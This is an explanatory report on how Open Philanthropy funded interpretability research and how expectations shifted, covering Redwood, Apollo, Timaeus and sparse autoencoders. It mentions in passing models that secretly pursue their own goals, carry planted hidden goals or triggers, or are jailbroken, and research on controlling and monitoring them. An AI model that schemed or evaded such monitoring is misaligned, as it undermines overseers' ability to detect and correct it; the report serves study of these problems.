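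The original work on causal abstraction also predates Open Philanthropy's funding. Geiger introduced the interchange test with colleagues in 2020, developed it further at Stanford in 2021, and published the first version of the general theory with Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard in January 2023. Open Philanthropy began funding Geiger's group in September 2024 and Potts's research in 2025. The paper on the expanded theory lists Geiger's group alongside Stanford, so the funding may have helped with that version.

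## What happened to the nonprofits that began with interpretability?

Redwood Research and Apollo Research became known partly for interpretability, and both later put most of their effort into other work. Open Philanthropy gave them $29.1 million in startup and general support between 2021 and 2024, about twice the broad total for interpretability. Timaeus, a smaller group that received a similar kind of grant, kept to its interpretability agenda.

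| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Redwood | $9,420,000 | General support (four grants) |
| August 2022 | Redwood | $10,700,000 | General support for 18 months |
| June 2023 | Redwood | $5,300,000 | General support |
| June 2023 | Apollo | $1,535,480 | Startup costs |
| May 2024 | Apollo | $2,178,700 | General support |
| January 2025 | Timaeus | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses (two grants) |

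The Redwood dates come from Longterm Wiki's *General Support*, which also lists $1.1 million for research collaborations in May 2025. Nick Beckstead, who helped run the 2021 call, investigated the first four grants to Redwood, according to Open Philanthropy.

### Redwood's circuit for names

Redwood's first safety project, in mid-2021, was a classifier meant to stop a language model from continuing a story with an injury. Redwood added interpretability late that year. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined in December 2021, give a frank account of that work in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Redwood took up the subject because Anthropic had shown it unpublished work by Olah and his collaborators, Paul Christiano had some ideas to try, and Shlegeris thought interpretability suited his strength in mathematics.

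He told a colleague, Rowan Wang, to "find the biggest circuit ever". Wang and others published the result in 2022 as *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model's attention is divided among 144 units called heads. The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 of them, which mostly carry out a three-step procedure:

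1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others pass this on, so that later heads take less information from "John".
3. The last heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages over many sentences, which contain no information about these particular names. The 26 remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John". But the circuit was more complicated than the three steps suggest. When the researchers switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads copied it instead, and a few heads made the right answer less likely even with nothing switched off. Shlegeris now thinks the paper helped the field, "if only to demonstrate" that such explanations don't work out as nicely as people would want.

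### Causal scrubbing and the winter of 2022

Redwood also wanted a general way to score explanations, and developed one called causal scrubbing. An explanation of a network makes claims about what doesn't matter as well as what does. Suppose a researcher claims that one head carries only the information about which name occurs twice. She should then be able to replace its activations with those from any other sentence in which the same name occurs twice, whatever else that sentence is about, without making the model worse. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the explanation allows, choosing the other sentences at random, and measures how much of the performance survives:

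score = (performance after scrubbing − chance) ÷ (original performance − chance)

If a model gets 90% of its answers right, guessing gets 50%, and the scrubbed model gets 70%, the explanation scores (70 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 50%. Geiger's interchange test checks whether a swap changes the output as an algorithm predicts, while causal scrubbing mostly checks whether supposedly irrelevant changes are irrelevant. This makes causal scrubbing good at exposing explanations that leave something out. The 86% that Segerie quoted for a two-layer language model was a causal scrubbing score.

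When Redwood applied the method to published explanations, Shlegeris found the numbers "pretty unimpressive". He and his colleagues had believed they understood some of these behaviours well. Greenblatt thought the literature had led them to overestimate how much anyone understood, though he acknowledged they might have read it carelessly.

Greenblatt's own project made him more pessimistic. He studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was", which matters a lot to a model's overall accuracy, whereas most researchers pick a behaviour that looks easy to explain. He found many small rules, some of which corrected others, and one of which gave extra weight to capitalised words. He couldn't find a simpler description that reproduced the model's choices without training another model. This is what Hendrycks and Hiscott predict in their compression argument, and it happened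 even in tiny networks. Most of the work is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether a better method would have found more order.

He also concluded that the published successes may overstate what was found. Researchers may show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour and then report that they have found how the model does it, when many smaller mechanisms could together matter more.

In December 2022 Redwood was running the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), which brought people to Berkeley to learn interpretability and investigate small models. Some of the staff already had doubts. During a week's break, Shlegeris, who had been lecturing there, asked himself whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much effort. He and Greenblatt then went through the problems they hoped it would solve, and for almost every one they could think of an easier solution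 that didn't require a human-readable explanation.

Redwood's researchers spent early 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give them a clear advantage. In one project, on detecting hidden triggers while a model runs, simple methods beat the more sophisticated ones they had developed. Their new direction, research on control, came out of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who asked what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Their answers mostly involved limiting what a model could do or catching it misbehaving. Two or three people finished the first paper on control in about four months.

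Shlegeris now says Redwood should not have done interpretability at all. But both men put much of the blame on themselves for spending too long on infrastructure and on finding one method for everything, when they could have run simple experiments that nobody had tried. So Redwood's record is evidence against the explanations available in 2022, and weaker evidence about what a better-run programme could have achieved.

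### Apollo Research and the decomposition of weights

Apollo Research, which launched in London in May 2023, planned from the start to combine interpretability with behavioural tests. In an early job advertisement, Apollo said it wanted to audit the most advanced models for deception and expected the combination to give stronger assurance than behavioural tests alone. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes the new group as focused on "interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive".

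Apollo worked on both interpretability and model evaluations for about two years. In May 2024, its interpretability team proposed a way of describing activations in terms of features that interact as little as possible. The method worked on small networks but brought no substantial improvement on language models. In July, according to the list of its posts on GreaterWrong, Apollo published a test of language models' knowledge of their own situation and, ten days later, more than 45 ideas for interpretability projects.

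The team's best-known later work splits up a network's weights rather than its activations. Sparse autoencoders, which split up activations, leave open how the network computes them. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Apollo published in January 2025, looks for parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

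A layer with two inputs and two outputs might compute the first output with weights of 3 and 1, and the second with weights of 1 and 3. These weights are the sum of two simpler sets. The first set has weights of 2 and 2 for both outputs. The second set has weights of 1 and −1 for the first output, and −1 and 1 for the second.

| Input | Output of the full layer | First part alone | Second part alone |
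|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

For the input (1, 1), the first part produces the entire output, and for (1, −1) the second does. Every weight in the layer belongs to both parts, so nobody could find the parts by looking at weights one at a time. In a real network, the method has to search for parts like these among millions or billions of weights. The first demonstrations used toy models, and the amount of computation the search required was an obvious obstacle to using the method on larger ones.

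By then the team was losing people. Jake Mendel had left for Open Philanthropy in November 2024. By June 2025 Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo, had recently left too and was a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire (Filan, 2025, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*). In a profile on the funding site Manifund, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, describes Apollo as an evaluations organisation that focuses on risks such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

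Sharkey has continued the research. His team at Goodfire has developed two successors to the method, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, and in May 2026 he shared *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Apollo's specialisation is therefore weak evidence that decomposing weights had failed, since the people most committed to that approach moved to a company where interpretability was the main business.

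The funder's descriptions also changed. By May 2024, Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* mentioned capability evaluations first and interpretability second. The word order of a one-sentence summary is weak evidence, but the grant was 42% larger than the first, so the growth of Apollo's evaluations work evidently didn't deter Open Philanthropy.

### A company, and a group with several agendas

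Before he co-founded Apollo, Sharkey worked at Conjecture on sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. Conjecture was a London start-up founded in 2022 and backed by private investors. It published several pieces of interpretability research in its first year. In early 2023 it announced a different agenda, "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI systems from the outset to reason in ways people can follow. At least one investor-backed organisation turned away from interpretability, then, at about the same time as Redwood. But a young company has commercial reasons to change its plans, so this case can't show whether a nonprofit would have done the same.

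FAR.AI, founded in 2022, never depended on interpretability. Ten Open Philanthropy grants to it with published amounts total $8,227,250, and only the two for Alex Tamkin's research, worth $150,000, were explicitly for interpretability. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Stanford and FAR.AI published a method that makes a network build its activations from a small number of discrete codes, which are easier to label than neurons. The grants for his research may have helped pay for this work.

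Of the remaining money, about $3 million went to alignment projects by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, including $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)*. Nearly $2 million paid for a shared office in Berkeley, and a similar amount for workshops and other events. Another $1,085,000 was general support, including $625,000 from *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*.

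In 2025 FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments from Coefficient Giving and several other funders, and it planned to grow its research staff from 15 to more than 30. The announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists robustness, deception and formal safety cases as the research to expand, and mentions interpretability only among past achievements. A group with several research areas can give interpretability a smaller role without anyone having lost faith in it.

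### Timaeus, which kept going

Timaeus announced itself in October 2023 with a plan to study how structure forms in a network during training, an approach it calls developmental interpretability. The approach relies on singular learning theory, particularly a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. This number describes how the region of weight settings whose error is within a small margin, ε, of the best nearby error shrinks as ε does. The region's size is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

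Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its error is *w*². The settings with error below ε = 0.0001 lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If the error is *w*⁴ instead, they lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The coefficient λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A lower coefficient means more settings do almost equally well, which the theory treats as a sign of a simpler solution. Researchers can therefore track λ during training to look for stages at which the network becomes more complex, then find out what it learned at each one.

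Unusually, the founders said early on what would count as failure. In their 2023 application on Manifund, they promised that by the end of the grant they would know whether the approach "has legs". In its first progress report, Timaeus admitted two large doubts: whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities in big models, and whether its predictions held for realistic ones. Timaeus later declared the first stage a success in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, mainly because it could now estimate the learning coefficient. That is a real result, but it is a long way from detecting a dangerous model, and Timaeus was judging its own work in an application for more money.

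Timaeus's income grew quickly. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports that it raised $599,700 in 2023, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The $1.5 million is probably the $1,557,000 that Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists as two grants. If the $2 million is separate, the broad total for interpretability rises from $13.8 million to about $15.8 million.

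In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. That is more than 11 times the broad total. It would be a mistake to count all of it as interpretability funding, since roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from the UK's AI Security Institute. *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million, when calculating what an early donor to Timaeus had achieved, but the 20% is a guess.

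### Results, opportunities or funders?

Redwood is the clearest case of disappointing results. The low scores and Greenblatt's failure to explain "is" and "was" came before the control research, so the staff didn't invent their doubts to justify switching to it. But they told the story years later, after control had gone well, so their account may make the decision sound more orderly than it was. Redwood moved to control because it offered better opportunities. After months of weighing complicated interpretability methods against simple ones, its researchers could get a solid result in control in four months.

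Apollo fits the second explanation better than the first. Its staff had good offers elsewhere, and evaluations were in demand, receiving most of the technical safety money that Barnes counted for 2024. Apollo did both evaluations and interpretability, so it had an obvious reason to expand its evaluations work, whatever it thought of interpretability. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked it to.

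Funders' preferences seem to have mattered less at Redwood. Its August 2022 grant provided general support for 18 months, so when Redwood lost confidence in interpretability that December, it could have continued the work throughout 2023. Cotra's question did come from the organisation that supplied most of Redwood's budget. According to the EA Forum, that organisation had given $9.4 million by mid-2022, compared with nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A question from such a large funder has influence even with no condition attached. But Redwood had been asking itself much the same thing for years, and Shlegeris regularly gave talks about it.

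Timaeus is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy had not turned away from interpretability altogether. Timaeus received its first Open Philanthropy grants two months after Mendel joined the funder. His arrival may have helped, though the grant investigation could have begun earlier. Timaeus was also pursuing a different idea from the one Redwood had found disappointing, so its survival doesn't show that Redwood gave up on circuits too early. Greenblatt does worry that Redwood, his own organisation, may have overcorrected and now takes on too little research that would matter enormously if it worked.

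## What did sparse autoencoders promise, and how did expectations change?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find a model's features, which, according to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores as overlapping directions. SAEs became the most popular tool in interpretability in 2024 but lost much of their popularity in 2025, when simpler methods beat them in a series of tests. Open Philanthropy supported some of the early work on SAEs and some of the tests.

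### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers using the method look for directions that are rarely active but important when they are, on the guess that real features behave this way. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explained the guess in an interview with 80,000 Hours, using the organisation's podcast as his example. A language model has stored information about the podcast, but hardly any of the text it processes has to do with it. A direction for the podcast should therefore matter a lot on rare occasions and not at all the rest of the time. An arbitrary direction, which mixes many concepts, would be weakly active almost always.

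An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a vector of activations, *x*, from one layer of a language model and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, *h*, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version, which in slightly simpler notation is:

*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

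*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. The second equation is therefore the weighted sum from the standard model of superposition, except that the directions now come from training. The training procedure runs through activations from a huge amount of text and adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible:

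loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. They also hold every direction in *D* at length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making the features any sparser.

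The toy case with two neurons and three features, "wheel", "female" and "tree", shows what this does. When the input contains a wheel and a woman, the two neurons have activations of 0 and 1. Suppose training has produced the weights below, with both constants at zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Total for (0, 1) | Strength after ReLU | Direction | Contribution to *x̂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
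| wheel | (0.58, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.87, 0.5) |
| female | (−0.58, 1) | 1 | 1 | (−0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, 0.5) |
| tree | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (0, 1), so the reconstruction is perfect, and one activation vector has become two active features. Both have full strength, whereas reading off "wheel" with its own direction gave only half. The encoder can correct for interference because its weights don't have to match the directions, but it can't do so for every combination. With these weights, it would miss a wheel that appeared next to a tree, which is acceptable only if that pair is rare in the training text.

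If λ is 0.1, the loss here is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2, all of it from the penalty. Lowering both strengths to 0.9 gives a reconstruction of (0, 0.9), with an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. So training pushes the SAE to set the strengths slightly below their true values. If λ is 1, the loss is smallest when both features are off, so the SAE represents neither the wheel nor the woman. If λ is 0, the loss does not favor a sparse list.

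Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn, so its features have no names. To interpret a feature, they read the passages that activate it most strongly and guess what those passages have in common, or ask a language model to guess. According to Nanda, a typical SAE has around 100,000 features, and the largest he had seen had 12 or 16 million.

SAEs offered Olah's programme a way to replace hard-to-read neurons with readable parts automatically, even for concepts that no researcher had thought of.

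### The excitement of 2023 and 2024

Two groups published work applying the idea to language models at about the same time in 2023. Anthropic's researchers tried it on a tiny one-layer model. The features they found included three for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits that often appears in web links. According to Nanda, one was active on digits, which are likely to be followed by a letter, and another was active on Base64 that encodes ordinary text rather than gibberish. He said he would not have expected any of this.

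Anthropic's 2024 paper, Scaling Monosemanticity, extended the method to one of its Claude models. Anthropic also released a public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, in which it turned up the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then worked the bridge into almost everything it wrote, including the ingredients for spaghetti and meatballs. Nanda loved the demonstration, but he pointed out that a single success doesn't show how often steering works. The same method might have failed for the Statue of Liberty, for example.

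Other companies followed. In a progress update, Google DeepMind listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its interpretability team's two main goals. The team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Nanda said the project took about 20 petabytes of storage and as much computing as training GPT-3, a great deal for interpretability research.

The other 2023 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, came out of the MATS training programme, with Lee Sharkey as supervisor. Open Philanthropy funded one author's work on it, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to individuals, funded another's. The acknowledgements include Jake Mendel, who later became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and Nora Belrose, who received its largest interpretability grant.

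In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described the investment. The fund had paid Logan Smith, a member of the team, $40,000 every six months for two years, about $160,000 in total, and had also supported Cunningham. Speaking as a non-expert, Linch Zhang, the report's main author, considered the SAE work by Anthropic and by the independent researchers "some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023".

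A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because, unlike the independent paper, it contained enough evidence to persuade other researchers to build on it. Zhang found this argument plausible but not overwhelming.

The critic objected to the credit Zhang gave the grants. If the critic was right, the fund had paid for a weaker version of a result that Anthropic was about to publish anyway. The grants may still have trained people the field needed, since Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. Both Zhang and the critic assumed that SAEs were an important advance, but nobody had yet compared them with simpler methods on a wide range of practical tasks.

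Open Philanthropy also had a stake in this judgment. It matched donations to the fund two to one, so it indirectly paid for some of the fund's grants in this period.

### A sparse description can still be a bad one

Researchers want features that mean something, but they have no formula for meaning. The loss uses sparsity instead because it can be calculated, but sparser features aren't always more meaningful. If the toy SAE had room for a fourth feature, with the direction (0, 1), that feature alone could rebuild the vector for a wheel and a woman, at a penalty of 0.1 rather than 0.2. The loss would be lower, even though the network stores the two things separately. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely large SAE with exactly one active feature per input, which could reproduce every activation perfectly without explaining anything.

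A related fault, feature absorption, appears when one concept implies another. Nanda's example is a model with one feature for words that start with E and another for the word "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant", but the sparsity penalty is lower if the elephant feature also encodes the first letter. The other feature then becomes "starts with E, but isn't elephant", often with further exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that is active on 95% of them but misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who relied on a deception feature with similar gaps would get no warning about the cases it missed.

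Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most developers were judging new designs by how well they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. One common metric measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Nanda thought such numbers were hard to interpret. If an SAE preserves 90% of a model's performance, nobody knows whether that is enough to catch deception or whether 99% is needed.

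SAEBench scores SAEs on eight measures, including a more general form of the SHIFT experiment, in which researchers switched off features to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEs that rebuilt activations more accurately didn't reliably score better on the other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time, was somewhat worse than the leading designs at rebuilding activations but much better at keeping concepts separate.

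Making the SAE bigger, the obvious remedy for missing concepts, had mixed effects. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to describe. It also worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. This casts some doubt on the hope that scale alone would produce a complete and accurate list of a model's features.

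Nobody has such a list for a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen. The conference version of their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that three of the four SAE designs tested found only 7–9% of these features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ in important ways from a language model's activations, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a model like Claude. But an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the true features.

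Perhaps readable features are better evidence than good reconstruction. Researchers can score readability automatically by having a language model describe a feature from passages that activate it, then use the description to predict which new passages will. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, applies such scores to SAEs trained on transformers with random weights. The scores did not distinguish these networks, which had learned nothing, from trained ones.

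The activations of a random network still depend on the words it receives, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one particular word and easy to describe. A high score shows that someone can say when a feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it. This objection applies much less to experiments that intervene on features, such as SHIFT, because the researchers changed what the classifier did.

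### Do simpler methods work as well?

Golden Gate Claude had made SAEs famous as a way to steer models. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and tried to make the models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions.

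A language model gave every answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so one low grade pulls it down sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a passage. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

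| Method | Detecting (AUROC) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (further training of a few added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
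| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs on steering. Subtracting one average activation from another also beat SAEs, using only 144 examples per concept and far less compute than training an SAE.

The two SAE rows suggest that poor labels explain part of the result. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a better feature for each concept, detection improved greatly but steering didn't improve. They acknowledged that the automatically generated labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

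In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled SAE features with a procedure that uses supervision, and SAEs then came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. The original test therefore probably underestimated SAEs. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original results, and finding features without supervision loses some of its appeal if choosing among them requires it.

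Probing might suit SAEs better than steering. If SAE features match real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should learn from fewer examples and be less likely to pick up misleading patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They imitated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on a validation set, to see whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve results on new data.

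With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested harder conditions, with fewer examples, one answer much rarer than the other, or some labels corrupted. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. When the test data differed in kind from the training data, such as being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

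The researchers had hoped for the opposite. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they had repeatedly been misled by promising results for SAEs, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative. This is a good reason to be wary of earlier successes in which SAEs were compared only with weak alternatives.

### Google DeepMind changes course

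The test that drew the most attention came from Google DeepMind, one of the groups that had invested most in SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there published a comparison on a task that matters for safety, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text.

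Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected SAE probes to perform better on the new jailbreaks, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on activations that an SAE had rebuilt. Its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but about 0.05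 lower on the new prompts, so the rebuilt activations had lost some of the information that helps a probe generalise.

They offered several explanations. The SAE may have missed the right features, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case a linear probe succeeds by combining many related concepts. Under the second explanation, the SAE could describe the model correctly and still be poorly suited to detecting harmful intent.

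SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. While checking which features best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, the team noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probe they were comparing SAEs against. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar faults without an SAE, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

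The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. It said that its own result would not have justified this alone, but that it had also considered known faults in the features and other groups' negative results on steering, probing and removing knowledge from models. The few clear successes seemed to involve narrow or artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they did not call SAEs useless and continued to use them.

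These studies share some authors and SAEs, so they are not fully independent. Nanda is an author of the DeepMind comparison, the probing study and SAEBench. AxBench and both probing experiments relied on Gemma Scope, so a defect in those SAEs could have affected all three. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with different SAEs, and Nanda's team had little reason to want Gemma Scope, its own release, to look bad. The evidence is fairly strong that SAEs are a poor choice for detecting a concept someone can already define. It is weaker for steering, given Jørgensen and Hansen's result, and weaker still for models much larger than those tested.

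### Open Philanthropy's "significant breakthrough"

Open Philanthropy gave its own verdict in February 2025, a month before the DeepMind team announced its decision. In the guide to its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) called SAEs and the methods descended from them "a significant breakthrough for identifying representations". It then listed their problems:

- Features may have a more complicated geometry than separate straight directions.
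- The part of the activations that SAEs fail to rebuild seems important and isn't disappearing as the method improves.
- It is unclear how many of the features have a single meaning.
- The features may not be the most basic ones, since some of them split into smaller parts.

The praise is limited to finding representations and does not address whether finding them has made any AI system safer. Elsewhere in the guide, Open Philanthropy cited a study in which steering with SAE features reduced bias no more than careful prompting did.

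The projects it asked for fit this mixed assessment. It wanted researchers to test the assumptions behind SAEs, for example by searching for features that aren't sparse or don't correspond to a direction. It also invited work on decomposing a network's weights, the approach Sharkey and his colleagues had begun at Apollo Research. It preferred proposals that differed substantially from existing SAEs to those that tweaked a design to improve a familiar score. It advised applicants to use the relevant parts of SAEBench.

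Open Philanthropy helped fund the research that raised these doubts. SAEBench and AxBench both acknowledge its support. Two of AxBench's authors, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, are among Open Philanthropy's named interpretability grantees, and the paper thanks Mendel, who then co-wrote the guide, for discussing its direction and framing. Open Philanthropy had backed SAEs early, and it acted as a funder should by paying people to test whether they worked and not hiding the faults they found. It was less justified in calling SAEs a breakthrough without saying for what purpose, because AxBench had appeared the month before.

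### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all the unfavourable comparisons with probes, the researchers knew which concept they wanted and could collect examples of it. Olah's original argument was about problems that nobody had anticipated, where there are no examples to train a probe on. Nanda made the same distinction in his interview, saying that SAEs did badly on tasks where people knew what they were looking for and well on tasks where they didn't.

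In one of his examples, researchers gave an SAE-based method a collection of newspaper headlines and data on which ones readers had clicked, and used it to suggest what made a headline attractive. This is an established research problem, and the SAE-based method was better, faster and cheaper than existing methods. In another example, teams searched a model for a hidden goal that its developers had planted, and a team with SAEs won.

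Circuit tracing extends the search from single features to the steps between them. Anthropic's researchers replaced parts of a Claude model with a tool similar to an SAE that approximates what a layer computes, then drew a graph of the features that led to an answer. In On the Biology of a Large Language Model, published in March 2025, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it reaches the answer in two steps.

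That is closer to Olah's code review than anything a probe can provide, because a probe for Texas wouldn't show what the model did with the information. But each graph covers a single prompt, and the researchers said they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also have the faults of the features they are made from, including that the replacement doesn't capture everything the model computes. Smith and colleagues judged that SAEs and these related methods were unlikely to transform the field soon.

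The discovery argument also depends on accurate feature labels, because researchers using inaccurate ones will think they have found things that aren't there. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen found that features tended to cause the behaviour their labels described, even when they chose the features using only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment suggests that an SAE may miss or mix up most of the underlying features. Both could be true, because an SAE that finds a tenth of the features can still find useful ones, but its failure to find a dangerous feature wouldn't be evidence that the model is safe.

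SAEs are not always necessary for discovery, either. Nanda supervised a project in which researchers taught a model a secret word that never appeared in its training examples, then tried various ways of recovering it. SAEs succeeded a decent fraction of the time, but so did methods that used only the model's outputs. He therefore values SAEs mainly as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then check with more rigorous methods.

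### Nanda's pragmatic approach

Nanda, who had worked under Olah at Anthropic, once hoped that researchers might understand nearly everything important inside a model. Early in his career he identified the complete algorithm a small network had learned for a type of addition, which made the hope seem reasonable. By 2025 he thought this ambition had been worth pursuing but hadn't worked out. He described his change of mind as a move from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal".

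Nanda's main reason is that large models are too messy for interpretability to provide the kind of guarantee some people want. To be sure that a model isn't deceptive, a researcher would have to understand so much of it that the unexplained part was too small to contain any deception. Nanda no longer expects anyone to manage that. He doesn't expect any other method to provide a guarantee either, and compares doing so to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

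He proposes starting from a task that matters and trying every method that might work, including simple ones and ones that don't look inside the model. If SAEs perform best, he thinks researchers should improve them. Linear probes are his best example of what this approach can find. His team included them only as a baseline, but they worked so well and cost so little to run that he now thinks companies could use them on every conversation to detect misuse. He cautioned that people hadn't yet had much chance to try to fool them.

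Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people were working on this approach, using lightweight tools such as steering and probes without trying to explain the model completely.

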